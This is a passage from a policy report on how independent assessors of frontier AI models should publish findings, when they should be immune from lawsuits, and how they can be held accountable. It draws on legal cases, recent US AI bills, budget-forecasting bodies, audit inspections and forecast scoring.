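Expiry dates prevent people from relying on old reassurance, and they should depend on what the assessor found. Once testers show that a version of a model can write working malware, that finding stays true. But if they fail to get malware out of it, somebody with better tools may succeed next month. Findings that a model cannot do something, or that its safeguards hold, should therefore expire after perhaps six months, and sooner if the developer changes the model. After that, a regulator should treat the question as open.

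Governments can also agree on a response in advance. A minister could announce that a model's release will pause for 30 days if two separate teams show that it helps novices through a named stage of weapons work. Early evidence would then be enough to justify a pause while the assessor gathered more. This would sometimes delay a safe model, because the minister would be acting before there was proof.

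### Publishing without helping attackers

A full account of how a model helps people build a weapon could help somebody build one. But if the assessor publishes nothing, the public cannot check its work or notice when a politician has interfered. The usual solution is to write three versions of the report.

| Version | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Anyone | Every conclusion, its range and expiry date, the level of disagreement, whether the risk exceeds the government's limit, and a list of removals |
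| Confidential report | The developer and the regulator | The faults, the prompts that defeated the safeguards, and the test data |
| Classified annex | Officials with security clearance | Dangerous technical details and intelligence about possible attackers |

For a biology test, the public statement might say that the model substantially helps novices and exceeds the limit. The developer would learn which prompts got past its safeguards, and only the annex would name the laboratory steps that the model made easier.

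Nguyen and colleagues want the boundaries between these versions settled from the start, because undefined national security classifications tend to expand. The mandate should list the kinds of detail the assessor may withhold and state that embarrassment to the government or the developer is not a reason for withholding.

Participants in the workshop suggested sharing the structure of a risk model more widely than its exact numbers. Sharing the structure would work well for many cyberattacks, whose stages are public knowledge. It is riskier for biological weapons, because the order of the steps may be the knowledge an attacker is missing.

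Readers also need to know what is missing. METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss in its Anthropic study is a good start. An official assessor could go further by numbering its findings identically in all three versions and publishing an entry for every removal, such as this invented one:

> Two paragraphs of evidence for Finding 7 were removed at the developer's request as a trade secret. The assessor agreed to the first removal and objected to the second. Without these paragraphs, readers cannot check the upper end of the range. The conclusion is unchanged. The next review is on 1 June 2027.

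An entry like this shows who asked for the cut and how much it matters without revealing the secret. The review date matters because many secrets lose their value within a year or two, and officials rarely go back to release them unless they have to.

Readers can't tell from the log whether the secret versions support the public one. Someone outside the assessor, such as a public auditor or a legislator with clearance, should read all three versions and confirm publicly that their conclusions match. The assessor could also publish a digital fingerprint of each secret version, a short code computed from the file, on the day it finishes that version. If anyone later changed a word, the file would no longer match the published code.

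Some conclusions are dangerous to publish immediately. If the public statement reveals that a popular model's safeguards fail, attackers will start looking for the fault before the developer has fixed it. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publish whether or not the flaw is fixed. An AI assessor could use the same rule but tell the regulator immediately, so that the regulator can restrict the model in the meantime if the fault is serious enough.

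## Deciding whether the assessor can be sued

Even a careful assessor may call a dangerous model safe. If the model then kills people, their families could sue the developer and might also sue the assessor whose report helped the model reach the market. Official assessors usually have some *immunity*, which is legal protection from lawsuits over harm that follows from their findings.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the state's verifier law, gives the usual case against immunity from lawsuits. Lawsuits compensate injured people, and the fear of being sued makes others more careful. Immunity weakens that fear and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. The case for immunity is that an assessor did not build the product, usually earns a fee that is small compared with the possible harm, and may distort its findings if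 a mistake could ruin it. The strength of that case depends on whether the assessor is a government office, a private firm or an individual scientist.

### Public assessors

In July 1973 a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 near Paris, and smoke and toxic gases killed more than 120 people. Varig and the families of many victims sued the US government, arguing that its aviation regulator should not have certified the 707 because the lavatory's waste bin did not meet the fire safety rules.

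The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government when its employees are careless, with some exceptions. One protects *discretionary functions*, meaning decisions that involve a policy choice. The Supreme Court unanimously applied this exception in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). The aviation regulator had left manufacturers to make sure their aircraft met the rules, and its staff had only spot-checked the work. The Court reasoned that deciding how much to check with a limited staff is a policy choice, which judges should not second-guess in a lawsuit.

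*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the exception. A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family argued that federal officials had licensed it without receiving the required test data and had released a batch that failed the safety standards. The Court, again unanimous, let the case go ahead. Officials have no discretion when a law or regulation prescribes exactly what to do, so the exception doesn't protect them when they skip a required step.

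Another exception covers misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Court held that a couple who paid too much for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal could not recover the money from the government.

Suppose the US Commerce Department's testing centre had too few staff and chose to test a model on hacking but not on pathogens. The victims of a later biological attack would probably lose a lawsuit under *Varig*. If Congress had ordered a specific pathogen test for every model and the centre had skipped it, the victims might be able to sue under *Berkovitz*. The misrepresentation exception would probably bar a suit by a company that lost money because it relied on an inaccurate finding.

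British law protects some assessors more explicitly. People cannot claim damages from the Financial Conduct Authority unless it acted in bad faith or breached their human rights. After the investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, an official inquiry criticised the regulator's supervision. Investors could not sue the regulator for that, but the government paid many of them 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000. UK AISI was not set up by statute, so it has no such immunity, though a court might decide that it owed the public no duty of care.

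Public assessors should keep their immunity for honest judgements. Damages would deter them only weakly, because taxpayers pay, and in the United States the money normally comes from a central fund instead of the agency's own budget. But immunity should have a limit, and the one in *Berkovitz* is sensible: an agency can be sued for failing to perform a specific mandatory duty. A legislature can apply this rule by writing the most important tests into the mandate as duties, although the agency may then lobby for vaguer duties to avoid being sued. A compensation scheme like the British one can help victims who have no claim.

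### When rating agencies refused the risk

Private assessors can respond to liability by refusing the work, which a government office usually can't do. American rating agencies did something close to this in 2010.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells securities to the public must get an expert's written consent before quoting the expert in its registration statement, the main legal document for the sale. Investors can then sue the expert if the quoted part is misleading, but an expert who investigated reasonably has a defence. In 1982 the SEC exempted recognised rating agencies through Rule 436(g). Congress repealed the exemption in July 2010, after highly rated mortgage bonds collapsed.

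Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch refused to let companies quote their ratings. SEC rules required companies selling bonds backed by car loans and similar debts to disclose any rating that the sale depended on, so these companies could not sell the bonds publicly without the agencies' consent. The market stalled, and Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help.

On 22 July the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend enforcement action if it left the ratings out. The relief was meant to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. The agencies went on rating bonds without accepting the new liability.

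The agencies won because the government had made their product necessary but left them free to withhold their consent. AI verifiers could gain the same bargaining power. The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier starting up to a year after the government licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no qualified organisation sought a licence because they all feared lawsuits, the requirement would never take effect.

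This episode doesn't show whether liability would have improved the ratings, because the agencies never accepted it. An Australian case is more informative. In 2012 a court found Standard & Poor's liable to a group of local councils that had bought complex notes with its top rating and lost most of their money, and an appeal court agreed in 2014. The agency had used an important figure for market volatility from the bank that created the notes instead of calculating its own. The judges could identify a careless method without having to decide how risky the notes should have looked, and judges in an AI case would need to do the same.

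### The breast implant cases

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. In 2010 French inspectors found that it had been filling many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP had chosen and paid a German certification company, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system, and TÜV had approved it. PIP went bankrupt and had little insurance, so many women sued TÜV.

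Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV should have made unannounced visits, tested implants or looked at PIP's purchase records. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to do any of these things, but that a certifier that saw evidence of a possible fault had to take all the steps necessary to do its job properly. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV had had no reason for suspicion.

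French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. The women's lawyers had argued that PIP's records would have shown that the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

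A developer could similarly deceive an AI assessor, for example by giving it a safer version of a model than customers use. *Schmitt* suggests a reasonable test of carelessness here, namely whether the assessor followed up warning signs. A mandate should also require basic checks, such as comparing the tested model with the released one, so that the assessor is more likely to notice those signs.

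The litigation was a slow way to improve certification. The EU rewrote its medical device rules in 2017, four years before the Paris ruling, and now requires every certifier to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

### Individual scientists

On 31 March 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, six scientists and a government official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, met to assess the danger. Shortly before the meeting, De Bernardinis told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they were releasing energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

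Prosecutors charged all seven men with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and falsely reassuring information. Relatives testified that some victims would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor but had stayed inside because of the reassurance. The prosecutors accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although newspapers often reported that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict it.

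In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassuring statements and cut his sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court upheld these decisions in 2015.

The head of the national commission on major risks resigned in protest immediately after the convictions. In early 2013 officials passed on a warning of possible further tremors in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, and thousands of people spent the night outdoors, but no serious earthquake followed. One cautious warning doesn't prove that the trial changed scientists' behaviour, but it is what one would expect from a frightened assessor.

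AI assessors should speak for themselves, and no minister should summarise a finding before the assessor has published its own wording. In L'Aquila, residents heard the official's reassurance before the scientists had met. Governments should also promise to pay panel members' legal costs and any damages, unless the members deliberately deceived the public. US federal employees already have similar protection, because anyone who claims they were negligent at work generally has to sue the government instead. Such promises do not stop criminal charges, so a country that appoints a panel should check how its criminal law treats an honest but mistaken warning.

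### What the AI bills do

American legislators have tried protecting the developer, the verifier and neither of them.

| Measure | Can victims sue the assessor? | Does a good assessment protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Under ordinary law | Yes, except for intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, as signed | Under ordinary law | Only as evidence |
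| Illinois SB 315 | Under ordinary law | No special protection |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, June 2026 draft | After a catastrophe, only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct | No protection in its section on verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | The same as the draft, for licensed verifiers | No special protection |

The original version of California's SB 813 would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-designated private body had certified its model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of those bodies. Legislators later weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then dropped the presumption too.

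Under the law signed in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law also doesn't make a developer liable solely for failing to comply with a standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists a similar rule in the bill as amended in June. A developer can therefore use a good audit in court, but the law creates no new claim against a developer that was never audited.

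California gives its verifiers no immunity, and its courts have allowed suits against certifiers before. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for endorsing them carelessly. An injured person could try the same argument against an AI verifier that published a favourable finding.

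Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains no immunity for auditors. It doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

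The federal texts protect verifiers far more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, makes a licensed verifier immune from any claim over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by *wilful misconduct*, a term borrowed from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires an intentional wrong, so even gross carelessness doesn't qualify. The victim needs "clear and convincing" proof, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that followed its legal duties and the government's guidelines cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

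The drafters seem to have copied the medical law in a hurry. Their text would require victims to give details about the "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person, which makes no sense for a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act removed that passage but kept nearly all the rest. It also removed the rule that the section on verifiers would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, so the immunity would be permanent.

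The immunity has several other defects:

- The exception covers only death and serious injury. If a verifier deliberately lied about a model that then destroyed $2 billion of property, the owners could not sue it.
- The immunity covers only catastrophes as the bill defines them. Read literally, a verifier could be liable for carelessness that contributed to 40 deaths but not to 4,000.
- It covers verifiers that judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Auditors who check only whether the developer followed its own safety framework have no immunity, although the same firm might do both jobs.
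- It does not cover claims by a developer that lost sales because of a mistaken warning. A verifier could therefore face a lawsuit for wrongly raising the alarm but almost never for wrongly staying quiet.

The last defect is the most serious, because the developer also chooses and pays the verifier. A contract could stop the developer from suing, but the bill doesn't require one. Congress should instead protect verifiers from lawsuits over honest warnings and leave them liable for careless reassurance.

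### Why liability deters weakly

The best argument for immunity is that most verifiers are too small to pay for a catastrophe. A verifier with $50 million in assets can pay for at most 5% of a $1 billion harm. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. Kalkar and colleagues expect some verifiers to be individual consultants, who could pay far less.

Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the chance of wrongly passing a model that causes $1 billion of harm by one percentage point. The test is worth $10 million to society (1% of $1 billion), so the verifier should run it. But it would reduce the verifier's expected loss by only $500,000 (1% of the $50 million it would lose), so a verifier that cared only about money would skip it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the test would be worth $250,000 to the verifier.

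Liability can also be too frightening for a small firm. If the same verifier earned $3 million for a few months' work but had a 2% chance of facing a ruinous claim, it might turn down the developers with the most dangerous models, although they need assessment most. Or it might take the job and exaggerate every risk, since victims rarely sue over a warning. The developer and the public would then have trouble telling a serious warning from a defensive one.

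### Insured liability for carelessness

None of this shows that assessors should be immune from lawsuits, because insurance can make liability matter to a small firm without bankrupting it. If the verifier in the example had to carry $250 million of cover, the $2 million test would reduce the expected insurance payout by $2.5 million. An insurer that noticed the difference could lower the premium for a verifier that ran the test by enough to cover the test's cost. The EU already requires the private bodies that certify medical devices and high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance.

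The insurer would also have a reason to ask how the verifier chose its tests, kept records and followed up warning signs. The verifier would face these questions every time it renewed its cover, even if nobody ever sued it. Other checks can also put an assessor's methods under some scrutiny, but they don't give injured people a legal claim.

Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so they may charge too much or refuse to cover the worst cases. A cap on damages would make the risk easier to insure, and the government could act as insurer if private companies declined. The developers' levy could cover the standard premium, which would keep small non-profits in the market. The assessor should pay any surcharge for poor methods itself, because otherwise it would have little reason to improve them.

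Capping the verifier's liability would be unfair to victims if the verifier were the only defendant with money, as TÜV nearly was after PIP went bankrupt. But most frontier AI developers large enough to need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could pay a $1 billion claim. The developer should therefore remain liable for the whole harm, and a favourable assessment should count only as evidence that it took care, as in California.

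Courts would still need a way to distinguish carelessness from bad luck, which is hard when experts disagree about the right tests. They could compare what the assessor did with the plan it recorded before it started. A liability clause could read as follows, though the amount is only a suggestion:

> No one may sue the Verifier for warning in good faith that a model is dangerous. Anyone who suffers injury or property damage from a model may sue the Verifier over a favourable finding if the Verifier carelessly departed from its recorded plan, ignored signs of danger, or relied on a developer's claim without checking it when the Verifier reasonably could have. Damages for carelessness may not exceed $250 million per incident, and the Verifier must carry insurance for that amount. There is no limit on damages for deliberate deception. A favourable finding does not protect the developer from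 liability.

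## Holding an assessor to account without liability

An assessor that nobody can sue still worries about blame. Suppose a public testing institute expects 100 units of blame (hostile headlines, angry hearings, a smaller budget) if it clears a model that then causes a disaster, and 5 units if it warns about a model that would have been harmless. If the chance of disaster is p, the institute can expect 100p units of blame for clearing the model and 5(1 − p) for warning about it. Warning therefore brings less expected blame whenever p is above 5/105, or about 4.8%.

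That calculation leaves out harm to the public. If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the public would want a warning once the chance of disaster reached about 0.1%, and the institute would stay quiet too often. If a disaster would do only 10 times as much harm, the public's threshold would be about 9%, and the institute would warn too often.

An assessor that depends on the industry has the opposite incentive. It might expect 20 units of blame for a missed disaster, because the developer would take most of the criticism, and 30 for a false alarm that lost it the next contract. It would then warn only if the chance of disaster was above 30/50, or 60%, so it would stay quiet about a model with a 50% chance of causing one.

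Raising both penalties in proportion doesn't fix this, because the threshold stays where it was. It is better to judge how the assessor reached its finding, rather than how events turned out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The paper proposes asking whether the people who made a decision disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, so a careful decision would pass even if it turned out badly.

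### Publishing past errors

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the government's official economic forecasts since 2010, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) shows that the government borrowed £152 billion in 2024–25, compared with the £87 billion the OBR had forecast in March 2024. The forecast the OBR made a year earlier was too low by almost the same amount.

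The OBR divides each error into the parts that came from later policy changes, the economy, changes in how statisticians classify spending, and its own forecasting. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than it expected, and the government also raised spending in its autumn 2024 Budget, which the OBR could not have assumed in advance. The report also lists what the OBR has corrected or learned. For example, it has changed its assumption about how far energy prices feed into other prices, and found that it had consistently underestimated revenue from a tax on insurance premiums.

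In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts the federal budget for Congress. CBO (2026) compares the errors in its June 2024 projections for the 2025 fiscal year with its average errors over several decades:

| | Projection | Outcome | Error | Average past error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.9 trillion | $5.2 trillion | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | $6.9 trillion | $7.0 trillion | 2% too low | 3% |
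| Deficit | $2.0 trillion | $1.8 trillion | Too high by 0.7% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |

The last column makes the review much more useful because it shows that 2025 was an ordinary year for CBO. The agency also explains why customs duties were so much higher than it projected. It had projected $76 billion because it has to assume that current policy continues, but the administration raised tariffs and collected $195 billion. CBO counts the difference as an error and also publishes the results without customs duties, which reduces the error in its deficit projection to 0.3% of GDP.

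An AI assessor would need to separate its errors in the same way. If it warns that a model will help hackers and the developer then blocks the relevant requests, a year without such attacks doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

An assessor should also choose its comparisons in advance. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament, the OBR's forecasts of growth and borrowing have typically been more accurate than the Treasury's were before 2010. But a 2023 OBR paper finds that the pandemic has made the OBR's average errors larger than the Treasury's at every horizon. The OBR was not to blame for the pandemic, but an assessor that could drop its worst years afterwards could make its record look better than it is. CBO faces a tougher comparison, because CBO (2025) compares its economic forecasts, going back to 1976, with those of the administration and private forecasters over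 the same years.

Published reviews don't eliminate every recurring error. In a review quoted by MNI, a financial news service, the OBR found that it had on average underestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and overestimated it by 0.7 points five years ahead. Outside forecasters showed the same pattern, so political pressure is probably not the cause, but more than a decade of reviews had not corrected it.

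The evidence that bodies like the OBR do some good is stronger. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites studies in which fiscal rules monitored by an independent body reduced governments' borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. At Britain's current debt, that would save £37 billion to £55 billion a year. The figures cover the rules and the body together, so they don't show how much the published reviews contribute, and governments that set up such bodies may be more careful with money anyway.

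### Inspecting the assessors

A forecaster can compare its forecasts with what happened, but an auditor's mistakes may stay hidden for years, so someone has to review its audit files. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US overseer of financial auditors, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) choose a sample of finished audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign. If not, they record a deficiency, even if the company's accounts later prove correct. The audit firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board publishes the final version. The board keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. On 1 September, it published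 such criticisms from two earlier reports, according to the PCAOB (2026). A similar rule would give AI verifiers a good reason to fix their methods quickly.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
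| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these rates are probably worse than the rates across all the firms' audits. The trend is harder to interpret. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspector may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the four largest firms would have had a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. The board also published no study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before.

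The blog describes this as speculation about a confidential process. Inspectors still found faults in a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they hadn't stopped looking for them, but they may have been lenient towards only the biggest firms. Penalties on auditors also halved in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The same doubt applies to bad results. The four firms' combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The rise might reflect worse audits or stricter inspectors.

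An inspectorate for AI verifiers would also face the problem of lenient inspectors. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that verifiers record which tools and data were connected to the model and what they left out. The inspectorate could use these records to reopen finished assessments. It should also plant faults and report how many each verifier found. Because the inspectorate knows how many faults it planted, a lenient inspector would find it harder to overstate a verifier's performance, but could still plant easier faults. An outside expert should therefore check the difficulty of a sample of the faults.

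### Calling in outsiders after an error

In its 2007 report, the IPCC stated that the Himalayan glaciers had a very high likelihood of disappearing by 2035 or sooner. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF and had no proper scientific basis. After the mistake became a scandal in early 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked.

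The council reported about five months later, in *Climate Change Assessments* (2010). It considered the IPCC's process successful overall, but found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. It also found that authors had assigned high confidence to some statements with little evidence.

Over the following year the IPCC's member governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors, new guidance on uncertainty and an executive committee to act between full meetings. The council had wanted some members of that committee to come from outside the IPCC, but governments filled it with the panel's own officers. There have been too few IPCC reports since then to show whether the changes prevented errors, but anyone who finds a mistake at least has a set procedure for getting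 it corrected.

This review happened because an embarrassed organisation asked for it, and a more stubborn one might not have. Fixed review dates avoid that problem. The OBR, for example, has an external review every five years, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Reviews every two or three years would be better for an AI assessor, because its tests may be obsolete within a year.

### Courts, hearings and lost jobs

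A court can examine how an assessor worked without making it pay damages. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Tobacco companies sued, and in 1998 a federal judge struck down the central parts of the assessment, partly because the law required the agency to consult an advisory group that included industry representatives and it had not done so properly. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2002, holding that courts had no power to review the report because it had no direct legal effect.

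The agency was right about smoke, and the tobacco companies used a procedural complaint to cast doubt on its finding for four years. But if courts cannot review purely advisory findings, an assessor could skip its own procedures without legal consequence. A mandate could allow limited review. A judge could decide whether the assessor had published its reasons, disclosed conflicts of interest and followed its plan, and could order it to redo a step. The judge could not substitute a different risk estimate, and the finding would stand in the meantime.

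*Legislative hearings* make assessors explain themselves in public. In May 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee questioned two of the OBR's leaders and Douglas Elmendorf, a former head of CBO (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Curtice and colleagues told the inquiry that the OBR should not have to negotiate its budget with the Treasury, whose plans it checks, and that three people are too few to lead it.

But legislators can only ask about what they know. Rost points out that when a developer refuses to give UK AISI a model before release, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament. Rost still rates the institute's accountability as "adequate", which seems generous given how much it depends on developers' cooperation. Questions may also achieve little, as members of Congress found when the American testing centre stopped publishing its results.

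*Loss of a licence* is the most severe penalty for a private assessor, and it has a mixed record. The threat didn't stop Gujarat's pollution auditors from filing false reports, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to check. Arthur Andersen had to stop auditing listed companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Only four large audit firms remain, so regulators have good reason to hesitate before destroying another. AI has even fewer qualified assessors, so a licensing authority needs smaller penalties it would actually use, such as a fine or a six-month ban on new work.

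*Resignation* works best when the failure is clear. On 26 November 2025 the OBR accidentally made its Budget forecasts available before the chancellor had presented the Budget. The OBR's *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025), published on 1 December, described the leak as the worst failure in the organisation's history. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the same day, according to PoliticsHome's *Richard Hughes Resigns As OBR Chair Over Budget Leak*. In its later annual report, the OBR blamed a badly configured website. Britain's cyber security agency then investigated whether earlier reports had leaked too.

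Nobody resigned over the £65 billion error in the borrowing forecast, and that seems right. Protecting a secret document is a definite duty, while a forecaster who had to resign after every large miss would soon forecast whatever everyone else did. But the leak made the OBR depend a little more on the ministry it is supposed to check. Curtice and colleagues report that the Treasury will now put the OBR's most sensitive reports online for it.

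### Scoring forecasts, and why it fails for catastrophes

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probabilities. Take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. The final score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Here are three imaginary assessors:

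| Event | Happened? | Assessor A | Assessor B | Assessor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes a set hacking test by June | Yes | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Second team breaks the safeguards within a week | Yes | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Developer reports a serious incident by June | No | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Model completes a set virology task by June | No | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.04** | **0.16** | **0.25** |

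Assessor C got three out of four exactly right but has the worst score, 0.25, because one confident mistake carries a large penalty. Answering 50% every time would have given the same score.

The score is useful for accountability because it rewards honesty. An assessor who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, against 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating or playing down the danger makes the expected score worse.

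But a score is informative only if there are enough events to test the forecasts against. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%. A year without a catastrophe is about 1.04 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second (0.99/0.95). These factors multiply, so it would take about 56 such years for the record to favour the 1% estimate by ten to one. Even if the true risk were 5% every year, there would be a 6% chance of getting through all 56 years without a catastrophe.

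In practice the record would be even less informative, because AI will change so much that the risk in the first year will be a poor guide to the risk in the last. A year without a catastrophe also gives the 1% forecaster a better score than the 5% forecaster, whichever is right. An assessor judged on its yearly catastrophe forecasts could therefore look accurate for decades by giving low numbers. One catastrophe would favour the 5% estimate by five to one, enough to cancel about 39 years without one, but that evidence would come too late.

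The assessor should forecast things that people can check within a year or so, such as the capabilities of the next models, the number of reported incidents and the results of planned evaluations. With 100 or so questions a year, a pattern in its accuracy would appear fairly soon. Someone else should choose most of the questions, because the assessor could otherwise fill the list with easy ones. The results should also appear beside those of a rival forecaster or a simple extrapolation of past trends, since the same score might be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones.

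If a forecast might change what people do, the forecasting question should state its conditions. For example, "Will a second team break these safeguards if the developer leaves them unchanged?" doesn't penalize an assessor whose warning leads to a repair. A good score doesn't prove that an assessor is right about catastrophes, but governments should trust an assessor's long-range estimates less if it is repeatedly surprised by what new models can do.

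### An AI body that would publish its own mistakes

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a body with unusually specific rules about its own accountability. The body would ask each developer who inside the company can stop a dangerous project, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can review it. It would not test models. A satisfactory answer would need a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to halt work, which somebody has already used or tested. A company that had never used or tested that power could say so instead.

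The body would have five to seven named members. It would publish each answer, say whether the answer held up, and give its reasons. The developer would see the judgement before publication, and the body would print the developer's reply beside it, unchanged. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the body's funding. Every year the body would publish a statement of its funding, decisions and mistakes. It would dissolve if no developer or investment fund had taken part after two years.

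Most of these rules would suit any AI assessor. The right of reply is especially good, because it lets readers compare the two arguments without letting the developer edit the finding. The yearly list of mistakes is a better commitment than most official bodies make, but the plan doesn't specify who would look for mistakes that the members had missed or left out. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member, which protects the body from politicians and companies but gives nobody outside power over it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that each new checker would also need checking. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea.

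The body's judgements could also mislead. A developer could pass by naming a senior person with a tested power to halt training, even if that person would never use that power. Readers might take the pass as evidence of safety, although the body would issue no certificates.

The paper proposes placing outside supervisors in each company with the power to stop work. Its most useful suggestion is that an independent body record and review the supervisors' decisions not to act. Before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. An AI assessor should also record each time its staff consider a warning and decide against it. If reviewers read a sample of these records along with the published warnings, the assessor has to justify both, and can't protect itself simply by warning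 about everything or staying quiet.

### Minimum duties for an immune assessor

Immunity should come with six duties. The deadlines here are suggestions.

| Duty | What the assessor does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Records its plan before testing and publishes it, with every later change, alongside the finding | Inspectors, who redo a sample of the work |
| Reasons | Gives the evidence for each finding and keeps a record of warnings it considered but did not issue | A court, on procedure only |
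| Dissent | Publishes minority views, with the number of people who hold them | Any member, who can complain to the outside reviewers |
| Conflicts | Discloses funding, shareholdings, recent jobs and attempts by officials or developers to change a finding | The body that appoints the assessor |
| Corrections | Publishes each confirmed error within 14 days, with its cause and the other findings it affects | Anyone, through a public form that the assessor must answer |
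| Scheduled review | Publishes its forecasting scores every year and has an outside review every three years | Reviewers chosen by the legislature |

A legislature should tie penalties to an assessor's duties. An assessor that misses a deadline should have to explain why at a hearing, while hiding a conflict of interest or a known error should be grounds for dismissing its head or withdrawing its licence. A wrong forecast made in good faith should lead only to an entry in the next yearly review.

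## Winning recognition and keeping it

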